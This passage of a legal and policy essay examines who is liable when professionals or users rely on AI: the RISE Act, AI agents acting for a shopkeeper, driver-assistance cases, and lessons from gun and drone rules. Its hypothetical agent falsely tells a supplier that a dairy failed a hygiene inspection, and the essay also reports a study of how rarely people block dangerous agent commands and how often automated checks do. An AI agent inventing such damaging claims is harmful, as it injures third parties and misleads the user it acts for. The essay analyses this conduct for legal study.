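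Medicine has no equivalent of Charlotin's database. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care AI Tools*, found only about 50 American court cases in which software of any kind had allegedly contributed to a physical injury. A misdiagnosis is harder to detect than a fake citation, which an opponent can look up, so the small number of cases is weak evidence that doctors are catching the software's errors.

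Large audit firms have more resources than most doctors or lawyers, but the evidence from them is no better. In 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, reviewed six of the largest firms and found that they did not formally measure how their automated tools, including AI, affected audit quality. The firms' auditors remain responsible for the results.

### The RISE Act

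The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (S. 2081) would protect AI developers from many lawsuits over professionals' use of their products. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the bill in the US Senate on 12 June 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. It had not become law by 1 December 2025, when it was supposed to take effect. Unless Congress passes it first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

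Section 3 defines a "learned professional" as someone who has specialised training, holds a licence, owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgement. Developers include companies that build or modify an AI product and companies that only sell one under their own name. Errors include false, fabricated or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, as well as a failure to do something the product is claimed to be able to do.

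Section 4 contains the safe harbour. Before releasing a product, the developer must publish two documents and then keep them up to date:

- a model card, which describes the training data, test methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards;
- the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance given to the people who rate its answers during training.

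The developer may remove trade secrets from the specification only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each removal in writing. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, how it fails and what work it suits.

In return, the developer is immune from civil liability for errors that occur when a professional uses the product to serve a client. The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. A developer that releases a new version or discovers an important new kind of failure has 30 days to update its documents. It loses the immunity if it misses that deadline and the omission causes later harm. The immunity overrides state law, except for claims of fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use. Section 5 preserves developers' other immunities.

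The bill keeps professionals' existing duties and adds no new ones. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, describes those duties as exercising due diligence, checking the system's output and standing behind their advice. Lummis argues that different liability rules in each state discourage investment, and that developers should not face lawsuits when trained professionals use their tools.

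There is a reasonable case for this. Unlike the developer, a doctor knows the patient, and many professionals carry insurance, so they are more likely than ordinary users to be able to pay damages. The publication requirements would also give professionals information they now lack. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of liability discourages developers from disclosing risks, whereas the bill would reward them for disclosure.

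But a doctor can learn from a model card how often a system fails, not whether it has failed with a particular patient. The bill would also excuse ordinary carelessness by the developer. For example, a developer could leave out a cheap filter that would prevent a common error, publish the error rate and remain immune, unless a court considered the omission reckless.

The cost could fall on patients as well as doctors. Suppose a jury would have put 70% of the fault for a $1 million injury on the developer and 30% on the doctor. If the developer is immune, the patient might recover only $300,000, or the doctor might owe the full $1 million, depending on how the state divides damages. If the doctor was not careless, the patient might get nothing, which is the gap in compensation that Selbst predicted.

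A narrower immunity could cover only errors that a professional can reasonably be expected to find, such as an invented case but not a faulty risk score. The developer would then remain liable for hidden faults that its carelessness caused.

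## Who answers for what an AI agent does on a user's behalf?

A user who uses an AI agent to do business generally has to honour the deals it makes. If the agent harms a third party, the user's liability is less certain and often depends on whether the user was careless. Users can realistically set an agent's permissions and spending limits, but they are much worse at approving its actions one at a time.

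### One order, step by step

Suppose the shopkeeper tells an agent to keep the shelves full and spend less. The agent can read the stock records, send email and pay with the shop's card. It misreads a record and orders 400 crates of milk, at $20 each, instead of 40. While bargaining with a second supplier, it also falsely writes that the shop's regular dairy has failed a hygiene inspection. The second supplier repeats the claim, and the dairy loses customers.

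| Step | What the shopkeeper could foresee | What the shopkeeper could see | What the shopkeeper could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the instruction | A vague goal leaves many choices to the agent | Their own words | Anything they think to rule out |
| Granting permissions | The agent might overspend or write to strangers | The settings, if the provider explains them | Large orders, new suppliers, unapproved email |
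| Planning the order | Some mistakes, but not which ones | The quantities, if the agent shows its plan | The milk order |
| Approving each action | That they will tire of reading requests | Whatever the request displays | Either act, if they read carefully |
| The order and message go out | Nothing more | A log, afterwards | Perhaps the delivery, but not the rumour |

The shopkeeper has the most control before the agent starts, when it is hardest to know what will go wrong. A limit of $1,000 per order would have blocked the $8,000 milk order even if nobody had noticed the mistake. The agent's false message about a dairy would have been harder to prevent. The shopkeeper could have required approval for every email, but bargaining was part of the agent's job, and few people would think to forbid such a lie in advance.

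Using several agents makes errors harder to see. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives the example of one agent inventing an inventory figure and others then reordering too much or too little stock. A shopkeeper who checked only the final order might miss the error, because the order would match the false figure.

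### Who pays for the milk?

A shopkeeper whose AI agent orders 400 crates from a supplier probably owes the supplier for all of them. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". Most American states have a similar rule. It protects suppliers, who could not safely accept automated orders if buyers could disown them later.

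Many legal systems make an exception if the other side knew the order was a mistake. A clerk who had sold the shop 40 crates every week might well suspect an error, but another computer program might just accept the order. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that a cryptocurrency exchange had wrongly cancelled trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer had known, because the programs could only follow the rules written into them. That test fits an AI agent poorly, since no programmer chose the quantity of milk.

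The shopkeeper could try to recover the money from the provider, but the provider's contract may prevent this. All six consumer contracts in *Terms of (Ab)Use* made the user responsible for outputs.

### Who answers for the rumour?

The dairy could sue the shopkeeper but not the agent, which is not a legal person and owns nothing. If a shop assistant had sent the message, the shopkeeper would probably be liable even with careful supervision, because an employer answers for wrongs that staff commit in the course of their work.

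It is unclear whether an AI agent should count as staff. American courts generally don't make a customer pay for the wrongs of an independent contractor, such as a plumber, who decides how to do the work. The shopkeeper likewise chose the goal and left the method to the agent. But a plumber can be sued and an AI agent can't, so excusing the shopkeeper would leave the dairy with a claim only against the provider, if it had one at all.

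The dairy could instead argue that the shopkeeper chose, set up or supervised the agent carelessly. Whether that argument succeeds depends on the steps in the table. A shopkeeper who had seen the agent invent a claim the week before and done nothing would be in a weak position, but one who had tested it and never seen it do so might owe the dairy nothing.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The word "used" covers private people as well as businesses, so the law could apply to both the letter-writer and the shopkeeper.

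The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". AB 316 does not make users automatically liable. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or should share the fault with someone else. The dairy would still have to prove its case, for example by showing a failure to take the ordinary care that California law already required. AB 316 prevents both the shopkeeper and the provider from blaming the agent, but leaves a court to divide the fault between them.

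In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

Making agents legal persons would not solve the problem by itself, because a victim would still need someone who could pay compensation or change the agent's behaviour. Corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace, as the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan points out (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, 2026). An AI agent may have no such person behind it. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes keeping agents without legal status but letting courts treat some of their conduct as intentional for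 particular legal purposes. The law firm Jones Walker explains that this conduct could then count against developers, deployers, integrators or users. That would help the dairy show that someone was liable, but a court would still have to decide which of these parties it was.

### Ayres and Balkin's answer

Ayres and Balkin, two Yale law professors, start by noting that many legal rules depend on what someone intended. A public figure suing for defamation in the United States, for example, must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. If an AI program has no intentions, a company could escape such rules by using one.

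Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Courts would also judge the people who design, maintain and use the program by an objective standard, usually reasonable care, not by their state of mind. American law sometimes requires proof of a speaker's state of mind so that people aren't afraid to speak. Ayres and Balkin argue that this concern doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect.

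Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". This suggests that the shopkeeper would be liable for the rumour even without being careless, just as if a human assistant had spread it. But they also describe liability for careless supervision, under which a careful shopkeeper would owe nothing. They allow for negligence, strict liability or a trustee's higher duty, depending on the task. The comparison with human agents is less helpful when a private person uses an AI agent for something they would never have hired anyone to do.

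The proposal would also require designers to choose training data carefully, test their systems, filter harmful output and keep up with new problems. Warning users would not excuse a careless design. Users who ask a chatbot for damaging claims about someone would have to take reasonable steps to check those claims before publishing them. Ayres and Balkin accept that users may one day reasonably rely on systems that rarely invent facts, so the user's duty could shrink as models improve.

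### Proposals that put more on providers

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want agents designed to refuse illegal actions even when doing so would not serve the user. They focus on high-stakes settings such as government, but the idea would also suit the shop. A provider that trained its agent not to spread damaging falsehoods could protect every user's suppliers, though the agent would still have to recognise that the claim about the dairy was false. This training would not prevent the milk order, because ordering too much milk is legal.

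Illinois bill SB 3590, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would make developers the main defendants. A victim would have to show that the developer lacked reasonable care. In a design claim, the victim would also have to show that a practical alternative would have reduced the risk without making the product much less useful. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially changed the product or intentionally misused it contrary to the developer's express warranty.

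The bill's definition of a deployer excludes businesses with fewer than 20 employees, so it would not reach most shopkeepers. They could still be sued for ordinary negligence, because the bill preserves those claims. The bill also needs clearer drafting where it lists what a victim must establish, because it joins careless design, careless warnings and a broken warranty with "and". Read literally, that would require all three, although later clauses treat them as separate claims.

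Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced SB 3590 in February 2026. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes it as still active late in the spring session, after a House bill had stalled. Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead shield developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they also met other conditions, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026).

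Maryland's HB 712 resembles SB 3590. According to Anguiano's *AI Liability and Product Safety* (2026), the Maryland bill would make developers directly liable for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken warranties, and deployers liable in some circumstances. A federal proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would limit contractual waivers of liability. That could matter more to the shopkeeper than either state bill, because it might stop a provider from using its terms to avoid responsibility for a careless design.

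As Anguiano notes, a 2024 EU directive extends product liability to software, including harm from updates and from systems that change through machine learning. Member states must apply it to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. But it compensates only individuals and excludes damage to property used solely for business, so it would not help the shopkeeper pay for the milk.

### When the user is an employee

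If the shopkeeper's assistant runs the agent, anyone it harms will usually do better to sue the shopkeeper, since the assistant may be unable to pay damages. An employer can also become responsible for agents it doesn't know about. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, cite a survey in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their AI use.

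Canale and Soulis built a program that looks for unapproved agents on company laptops and requires the employee to acknowledge a notice. They warn that a recorded acknowledgement does not prove the employee read the notice. A notice can remind staff of the policy and direct them to approved tools. An employer might also be tempted to add that staff are personally answerable for whatever their agents do.

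In France, that sentence could misstate the law. The country's highest civil court held in *Costedoat* (2000) that an employee who stays within the limits of the job is generally not liable to outsiders for harm caused while doing it. The employer is liable instead, and can normally recover its loss from the employee only for *faute lourde*, which requires an intention to harm the employer. An employee who intentionally commits a crime loses the protection against outsiders' claims, and a court might decide that using a forbidden agent went beyond the job. But clicking "I accept" does not make an employee liable for an honest mistake. The notice could accurately warn of disciplinary action.

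French employers also face limits on how closely they can monitor staff. Canale and Soulis explain that staff must know in advance about any device that collects information on them, and that firms with at least 50 employees must consult the works council before introducing monitoring. The data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive. Employers can more easily limit what an agent can access. An agent on an employee's computer normally has that employee's access, so an employee whose account cannot make large payments can't accidentally give an agent that power.

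### How often do people approve without looking?

The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of its requests for permission to act. Most requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not prove that people had stopped reading them. But many users had also arranged to receive fewer requests, with a quarter of interactive sessions starting in a mode that skips permission checks.

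Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

| Who blocked the dangerous command | Sessions |
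|---|---|
| Both the tester and the automated check | 137 |
| Only the automated check | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Requiring both kinds of approval would therefore have raised the success rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users might be more careful. Anthropic also used the results to justify making automated checks the default in its own product. The company found a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks. However, users chose their own mode and may have used different modes for different work.

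Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. They probably rejected some plans because they had changed their minds, not because they had spotted a danger, but the rejections still show that people pay attention to decisions they understand. The shopkeeper would probably do better to review one weekly order showing quantities and totals than to approve every step the agent takes to prepare it.

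Experience may also change how people supervise agents. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer actions one by one but interrupted the agent more often. This is a reasonable way to supervise an agent that works while its user watches, but it is much less useful to a shopkeeper whose agent places orders overnight.

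These results also matter for liability. If the agent asked about the milk after 50 routine requests, the shopkeeper's click is weak evidence that the shopkeeper thought about the decision. A court that treated the click as proof would create one of Elish's moral crumple zones.

### What official guidance asks

IMDA's framework says that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale. It describes four levels of human involvement: approving every step, approving significant steps, approving only critical steps such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount, and observing, with the agent's actions open to audit afterwards.

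The framework addresses organisations and is not binding law. Under it, organisations should limit an agent's tools and access, require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly audit whether human oversight still works. They should tell users what the agent can do, what data it can reach and what they are responsible for as users. They should also consider training employees to supervise agents without losing their own skills. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that an update in May added examples of how organisations deal with agents from other companies and with automation bias.

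This is more realistic than telling users to watch everything, but much of it depends on an employer with staff and technical knowledge. A shopkeeper buying an agent from a provider can set only the limits the product offers. The provider could apply most of the framework in advance by starting every new shop with a low spending limit and a short list of suppliers.

### How the law divides fault for driver assistance

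A driver using assistance software is in a similar position, because the software does most of the driving but the driver must be ready to intervene. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he bent down to find a dropped phone and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

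In August 2025 a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, Parameter reports. The jury set total compensation at about $129 million, with Tesla's share being $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims.

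Tesla argued that it should not pay for a distracted driver's behaviour. But the jury found that the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make such inattention possible, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported it. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla planned to appeal.

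The case shows that a jury can blame a careless user heavily and still hold the manufacturer responsible for encouraging the carelessness. A provider whose agent produces dozens of hurried requests could face the same argument. But one verdict is weak evidence of what usually happens. Fortune (2025) noted that many similar cases against Tesla had been dismissed or settled before trial.

The United Kingdom divides responsibility more clearly for vehicles that the government authorises to drive themselves. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" while the self-driving feature is on and they are not controlling the vehicle. The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. The law firm Shoosmiths explains in *Automated Vehicles Act* that an authorised company is responsible for the driving instead.

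The user keeps a few duties, mostly concerning things a person in the driving seat can know and control. The immunity ends if the vehicle has signalled the user to take over and the period for doing so has passed, unless the offence results from the vehicle breaching certain requirements of its authorisation. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, or a user who deliberately tampers with the equipment so that the feature works where it shouldn't. Using a vehicle whose condition a careful user would obviously recognise as dangerous is a separate offence.

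The immunity covers only criminal offences. An earlier law from 2018 governs compensation: the insurer generally pays victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Parts of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* are not yet in force, so nobody can say how well this division of responsibility works in practice.

A similar scheme for AI agents would need someone to decide which tasks an agent can safely do alone. A regulator might authorise an ordering agent to make purchases below a set amount from registered suppliers, and make its provider answer for them. The shopkeeper would remain responsible for raising the limit or ignoring a clear request to take over. An agent that can write anything to anyone would be much harder to authorise, because that work has no test comparable to the "careful and competent driver" standard.

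## What do gun laws show about duties on owners?

Duties on American gun owners can probably save lives, but decades of research have rarely established how many. The evidence is strongest for laws that punish adults who leave guns within a child's reach. It is weaker for purchase permits, and there is hardly any for compulsory training or insurance. These results apply only partly to AI, because most AI providers keep control of their models, whereas a gun maker loses control of each gun it sells.

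### How strong is the evidence?

Federal law requires licensed dealers to run a background check before selling a gun, to find out whether a criminal record or something else bars the buyer from owning one. It does not require a licence to buy or own a gun, according to Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws. States can add their own duties, and researchers compare states to estimate the effect of each duty.

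RAND, an American research organisation, has reviewed this work for a decade. The fifth and last scheduled edition of its review, released in January (RAND, 2026), draws on 207 studies of 18 types of gun policy. RAND rates evidence, from strongest to weakest, as "supportive", "moderate" or "limited", and calls it inconclusive when studies conflict or are too imprecise. The 2026 ratings in the table come from Napoletano's *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (2026). The rating for training is older and comes from RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020).

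| Duty | When it applies | RAND's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Background check at a licensed dealer | Before purchase | Moderate evidence of fewer gun homicides |
| Background check for private sales too | Before purchase | Moderate evidence of fewer homicides |
| Permit to purchase | Before purchase | Limited evidence of fewer homicides, with and without guns counted separately |
| Keeping guns away from children | During ownership | Supportive evidence of fewer gun suicides, accidental shootings and gun homicides among the young |
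| Safety training | Usually before purchase or carrying | Inconclusive (2020) |
| Liability insurance | After harm | Not among the 18 policies |

The ratings describe how confident RAND is that a law has an effect, not how large the effect is. A permit law can affect adult victims as well as children, so it could save more lives than a storage law even though the evidence for it is weaker.

### Connecticut and Missouri

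The best-known studies of permits compare two states that changed their laws in opposite directions. In 1995 Connecticut began requiring handgun buyers to pass a background check and take eight hours of safety training (Connecticut Public, 2015). Missouri had made buyers apply in person to their local sheriff since 1921, but repealed that law in 2007.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere estimated what would have happened without these changes. They mostly used a method called synthetic control, which combines several other states into an artificial comparison state whose death rate closely matched the real one before the law changed. They attributed any later gap to the law. The first studies estimated that Connecticut's law had reduced gun homicides by 40% over ten years, and that Missouri's repeal had increased them by 25%. For gun suicides, the estimates were a 15.4%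 fall in Connecticut and a 16.1% rise in Missouri.

McCourt and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2020 with more years of data. The estimates below come from slides by Webster (2022), one of the researchers.

| | Gun homicides | Gun suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, 22 years after the law | 28% lower | 33% lower |
| Missouri, from 2008 to 2016 (homicides) or 2017 (suicides) | 47% higher | 24% higher |

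The estimates kept the same direction, but the homicide estimate shrank by almost a third for Connecticut and nearly doubled for Missouri. Connecticut Public (2019) reports a different estimate for Missouri, an increase in gun homicides of only 17% to 27% through 2016.

To test the Connecticut result, the researchers ran the same calculation on 32 states that had not adopted the law. None had a larger fall relative to its own comparison. If the law had no effect, Connecticut would have had the largest relative fall of the 33 states by chance about 3% of the time.

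Missouri's result is less convincing, because homicides without guns also rose, by 18%. Repealing a gun permit requirement would not obviously cause more stabbings, so something else may have made the state more violent. If it also raised gun homicides by 18%, the repeal would account for an increase of about 25% instead of 47%. This rough correction is consistent with the earlier estimates. Police records also give some evidence that the repeal had an effect. Between 2008 and 2019, the repeal was associated with a rise of five percentage points in the share of guns recovered by Missouri police that had been bought in the state.

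Neither study can isolate the effect of one duty. Connecticut introduced training and police permits together, so either could have caused the fall in deaths. Missouri's old permit did not require training, which suggests that a permit can work without training.

Siegel (2024), in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, compared 48 states and found lower gun homicide rates where buyers needed a permit, but not where the law required background checks on all sales without requiring a permit. This is hard to reconcile with RAND's moderate rating for checks on private sales. Such disagreements are common in the field. As Murphy and Morral (2026) explain in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*, there are only 50 states to compare, homicides are statistically rare, and states often pass several gun laws within a few years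 of each other.

### Why a visit to the police might help

A permit law makes the buyer's duty a single act in a single place, and a seller can check that the buyer has done it by asking to see the permit. Daniel Webster told Medical Xpress (2015) that licensing is particularly good at stopping people from buying guns for others who cannot legally own them. Someone willing to lie on a form in a shop may be less willing to lie in front of a police officer.

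Many offenders never go through a background check. In a 2016 survey of American prisoners by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, only 7% of those who had a gun during their offence had bought it in their own name from a licensed dealer. About 43% had got it on the street or from the underground market. Permits can still affect these people indirectly, because most illegal guns were first sold legally, and they are harder to get when few people are willing to buy them on an offender's behalf.

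A prohibition also works better when the law requires someone to carry it out. RAND finds moderate evidence that banning people under domestic violence restraining orders from having guns reduces killings of partners. According to Napoletano, the evidence is stronger where the law also requires them to hand over the guns they already own.

### A storage duty that nobody inspects

Gun storage laws may be hard to enforce because police have no routine way to check how people keep guns at home. Prosecutors usually learn that a child lives with a loaded, unlocked gun only after someone has been shot. The Trace (2020), a news site that covers gun violence, explains that child-access laws let the authorities charge adults who give children unsupervised access to a gun, whether or not they meant to. It cites an estimate that 4.6 million American children live with at least one loaded, unlocked gun.

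Yet child-access laws have the strongest evidence of any that RAND reviewed. In *Changes in Firearm Mortality Following the Implementation of State Laws*, Schell, Cefalu and colleagues (2020) studied state laws from 1970 to 2016, comparing yearly changes in gun deaths for six years after each law with changes in states that had not passed one. They calculated a 97% probability that child-access laws were associated with a fall in gun deaths. More states have passed these laws than have changed their permit rules, so the estimate depends less on one or two states. Napoletano adds that the evidence is strongest for laws that cover careless storage.

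Surveys of owners are less encouraging. *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US* found no association between living in a state with such a law and safer storage, except where the laws were strictest, after adjusting for other differences between owners. The association also appeared only in the counties with the fewest social disadvantages, where a gun safe may be easier to afford. Owners reported their own habits, so some may have claimed to lock up guns they leave out.

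These findings can be reconciled if a small change in behaviour prevents many deaths, or if the laws mostly influence the parents whose children are at greatest risk. Part of the fall in deaths may also have had another cause. The duty has two advantages that many private duties lack. A lock is cheap, and most parents already want to protect their children, so they may only need a reminder from the law.

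The threat of prosecution is real but probably adds less. In 2024, Michigan juries convicted both parents of involuntary manslaughter after their teenage son had killed four students at his school with a gun his father had bought. Michigan had no safe-storage law at the time of the shooting. A specific law makes the duty clearer in advance, but prosecutors could already bring charges in an extreme case without one.

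### Training and insurance

Training may still be useful despite the lack of evidence for it. States often require it alongside a permit, as Connecticut does, so researchers cannot easily tell which of the two had an effect. Training might also prevent accidents without reducing the much larger numbers of suicides and homicides, because a person who intends to kill already knows that guns are dangerous.

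In January 2023, San José, California, became the first American city to require gun owners to carry liability insurance. The policy must cover accidental shootings, and an ordinary home insurance policy may be enough. Owners must keep a form naming the insurer with their guns, and the city can fine owners who do not comply. Supporters hoped that insurers would charge less to people who used gun safes or took training.

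There is no good evidence yet that the rule has changed how people store guns or reduced shootings. Under Shavell's model, a large effect would be surprising, because a home insurer that never asks about guns will charge the same whether or not they are locked in a safe. Liability policies also generally exclude harm that the customer causes on purpose, so the rule offers little to the victims of most shootings. New Jersey passed an insurance requirement for people who carry handguns in public, but a federal judge blocked it in 2023, before it could produce any results.

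### The 2005 immunity act

While states were adding duties on owners, Congress reduced manufacturers' liability. The *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2005) bars most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over harm that someone causes by using a gun unlawfully. More than 30 cities and counties had sued the industry in the years before, mostly without success.

The act has several exceptions. A victim can sue a seller who supplied a gun to someone the seller should have known was likely to misuse it. A company can also be liable if it knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and the violation caused the harm. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used that exception to sue Remington over its advertising, and the company's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. But in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's attempt to use the same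 exception against manufacturers whose guns reached Mexican drug cartels.

The act also allows claims over defective guns, unless someone fired the gun in a deliberate act that was a crime. The Illinois Supreme Court applied that exception in *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009). A 13-year-old boy found his father's pistol, took out the magazine and thought the gun was empty. A round was still in the chamber, and he shot and killed his friend. The friend's family argued that Beretta should have fitted a device that stops the pistol from firing without its magazine. The court held that the act barred the claim because firing the gun was a crime, even though the boy had not meant to hurt anyone.

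Supporters of the act argue that a company should not pay because a criminal misused a lawful product that worked as designed. They also feared that the cost of defending lawsuits would bankrupt manufacturers and impose restrictions that legislatures had rejected. The argument is strong when the manufacturer could have prevented the misuse only by not selling guns.

The case for leaving responsibility with the owner is much weaker where a cheap change to the gun would have prevented the harm, as Beretta's device might have done. Manufacturers can also influence which shops sell their guns. In 2000 the federal agency that regulates gun dealers reported that about 1% of dealers accounted for 57% of the crime guns traced to active dealers. Some of those dealers sold more guns than others, but a manufacturer could still ask questions before supplying them again.

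There is some evidence that lawsuits can change products. In March 2000, Smith & Wesson agreed to fit locks, supervise its dealers and develop guns that only their owner could fire, to end some of the lawsuits against it. Gun buyers boycotted the company and the agreement soon collapsed, so liability was not the only pressure on manufacturers. Congress had also barred the federal consumer safety regulator from setting standards for guns, which left victims' lawsuits as one of the few ways to demand safer designs. Nobody can say with confidence how many deaths the immunity has caused or prevented, because it took effect in every state at once, leaving no state for comparison.

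### How far the comparison with AI goes

Gun permits work partly because a gun is a physical object that can be in only one place. Someone who wants an illegal gun has to get it from a person who sells, lends or loses one, and a permit requirement can make that harder. An identity check for a hosted AI service also controls access at a single point, but someone who fails it can download an open-weight model for free.

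An identity check would also burden far more lawful use than a gun permit does. People own guns mainly for hunting, target shooting and protection. RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science* estimates that about 15 million Americans hunt with guns each year and that more than 46 million took part in target shooting in 2021. If a compulsory check discouraged 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, 12 million people would lose a tool that few of them would have misused.

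The storage duty applies better to AI users. A user can protect an account much as an owner locks up a gun, and the provider can check that the user has a security key without entering anyone's home. The results for child-access laws suggest that people may accept such a duty if it takes little effort and protects something they already care about.

The argument for giving gun makers immunity is weaker when applied to AI providers. A gun maker cannot monitor how customers use its pistols or quickly fix a fault in those it has already sold. An AI provider can monitor use of a hosted model and quickly fix its faults, so it has less reason to blame the user for harm it could have stopped. The developer of an open-weight model is closer to the gun maker once the files are public, but it still chose what to train and release. The proposed RISE Act would at least require AI developers to publish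 information about their products in return for protection from some lawsuits, while the gun law has no similar requirement.

AI providers could also produce better evidence than gun researchers have. According to RAND, no regular survey has measured gun ownership in each state for two decades, and Congress has restricted access to detailed records of where crime guns came from. A provider already has records of its users' activity. It could introduce an identity check in some countries before others and compare the rates of confirmed misuse, with outside researchers examining the results. The comparison would have to include harm done with other models, because otherwise a provider could report success when its worst users had only switched to those models. A careful study of gun permits similarly counts all homicides, not only those committed with guns.

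## What do drone rules show about registration and traceability?

American rules make it cheap for a hobby pilot to register, pass a test and fly a traceable drone, but there is little evidence that they have made flying much safer. Tracing works best when the maker builds it into the drone, because the owner then doesn't have to do anything extra. Even so, police have often been unable to use the signal that the drone broadcasts, and few pilots are fined. An AI provider can trace an account on its own service much more easily than police can trace a drone, but open-weight models are harder to trace than drones.

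### What a hobby pilot must do

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires anyone who flies a drone purely for fun to pass a safety test first. Know Before You Fly's *The Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST)* describes the test as free, online and usually finished within 30 minutes. There is no minimum age, according to the FAA's *Section 2. Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS)*. The certificate never expires, and pilots must carry it when they fly.

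The next step is registration, which costs $5 for three years. It applies to drones weighing between 250 grams and 25 kilograms, and one registration covers all of a hobbyist's drones.

A drone that needs registration must usually also have Remote ID, which the FAA calls a "digital license plate". In flight, the drone uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to broadcast an identity number, its position, height and speed, and the location of the pilot or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal, but only the FAA can match the number to a registered owner, and it can give the owner's name to the police. A pilot can comply by buying a drone with Remote ID built in, attaching a small transmitter to an older one, or flying without either at an approved site. The FAA began full enforcement in March 2024.

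Hobbyists must keep the drone in sight, give way to crewed aircraft and normally stay below 400 feet. They also need permission to fly near many airports, which an automated system can grant up to a height set for each square on a map. Hobbyists made 187,134 requests for this permission in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*.

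People who fly drones for work need a licence. They must be at least 16, pass a supervised exam, take refresher training every two years and register each drone separately. The FAA had issued more than 493,000 of these licences by the end of 2025, and over 90% of candidates passed the exam.

As in the EU's AI Act, the stricter duties depend on whether the use is professional, which is only loosely related to the danger. An estate agent photographing a house with a 240-gram drone needs a licence, while a hobbyist with a ten-kilogram drone needs only the half-hour test. The EU's drone rules instead depend mainly on the drone's weight and how close it flies to people. Owners must register if their drone weighs at least 250 grams or carries a camera, with an exception for toys. Since January 2026, the United Kingdom has required anyone flying a drone of 100 grams or more to take an online test.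 It is also phasing in Remote ID, and most older camera drones are due to comply in 2028.

### How many pilots comply?

The FAA's *Compendium to FAA Aerospace Forecast 2026–2046* counts about 323,000 hobbyists with a valid registration in 2025 and estimates that they flew about 1.6 million drones. One registration can cover several drones, so the difference between the two figures isn't the number of illegal drones. The FAA also based its estimate on a survey of registered pilots, so the estimate doesn't measure how many people never registered. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, suggests that many hobbyists don't know they have to register or don't bother, but gives no figure.

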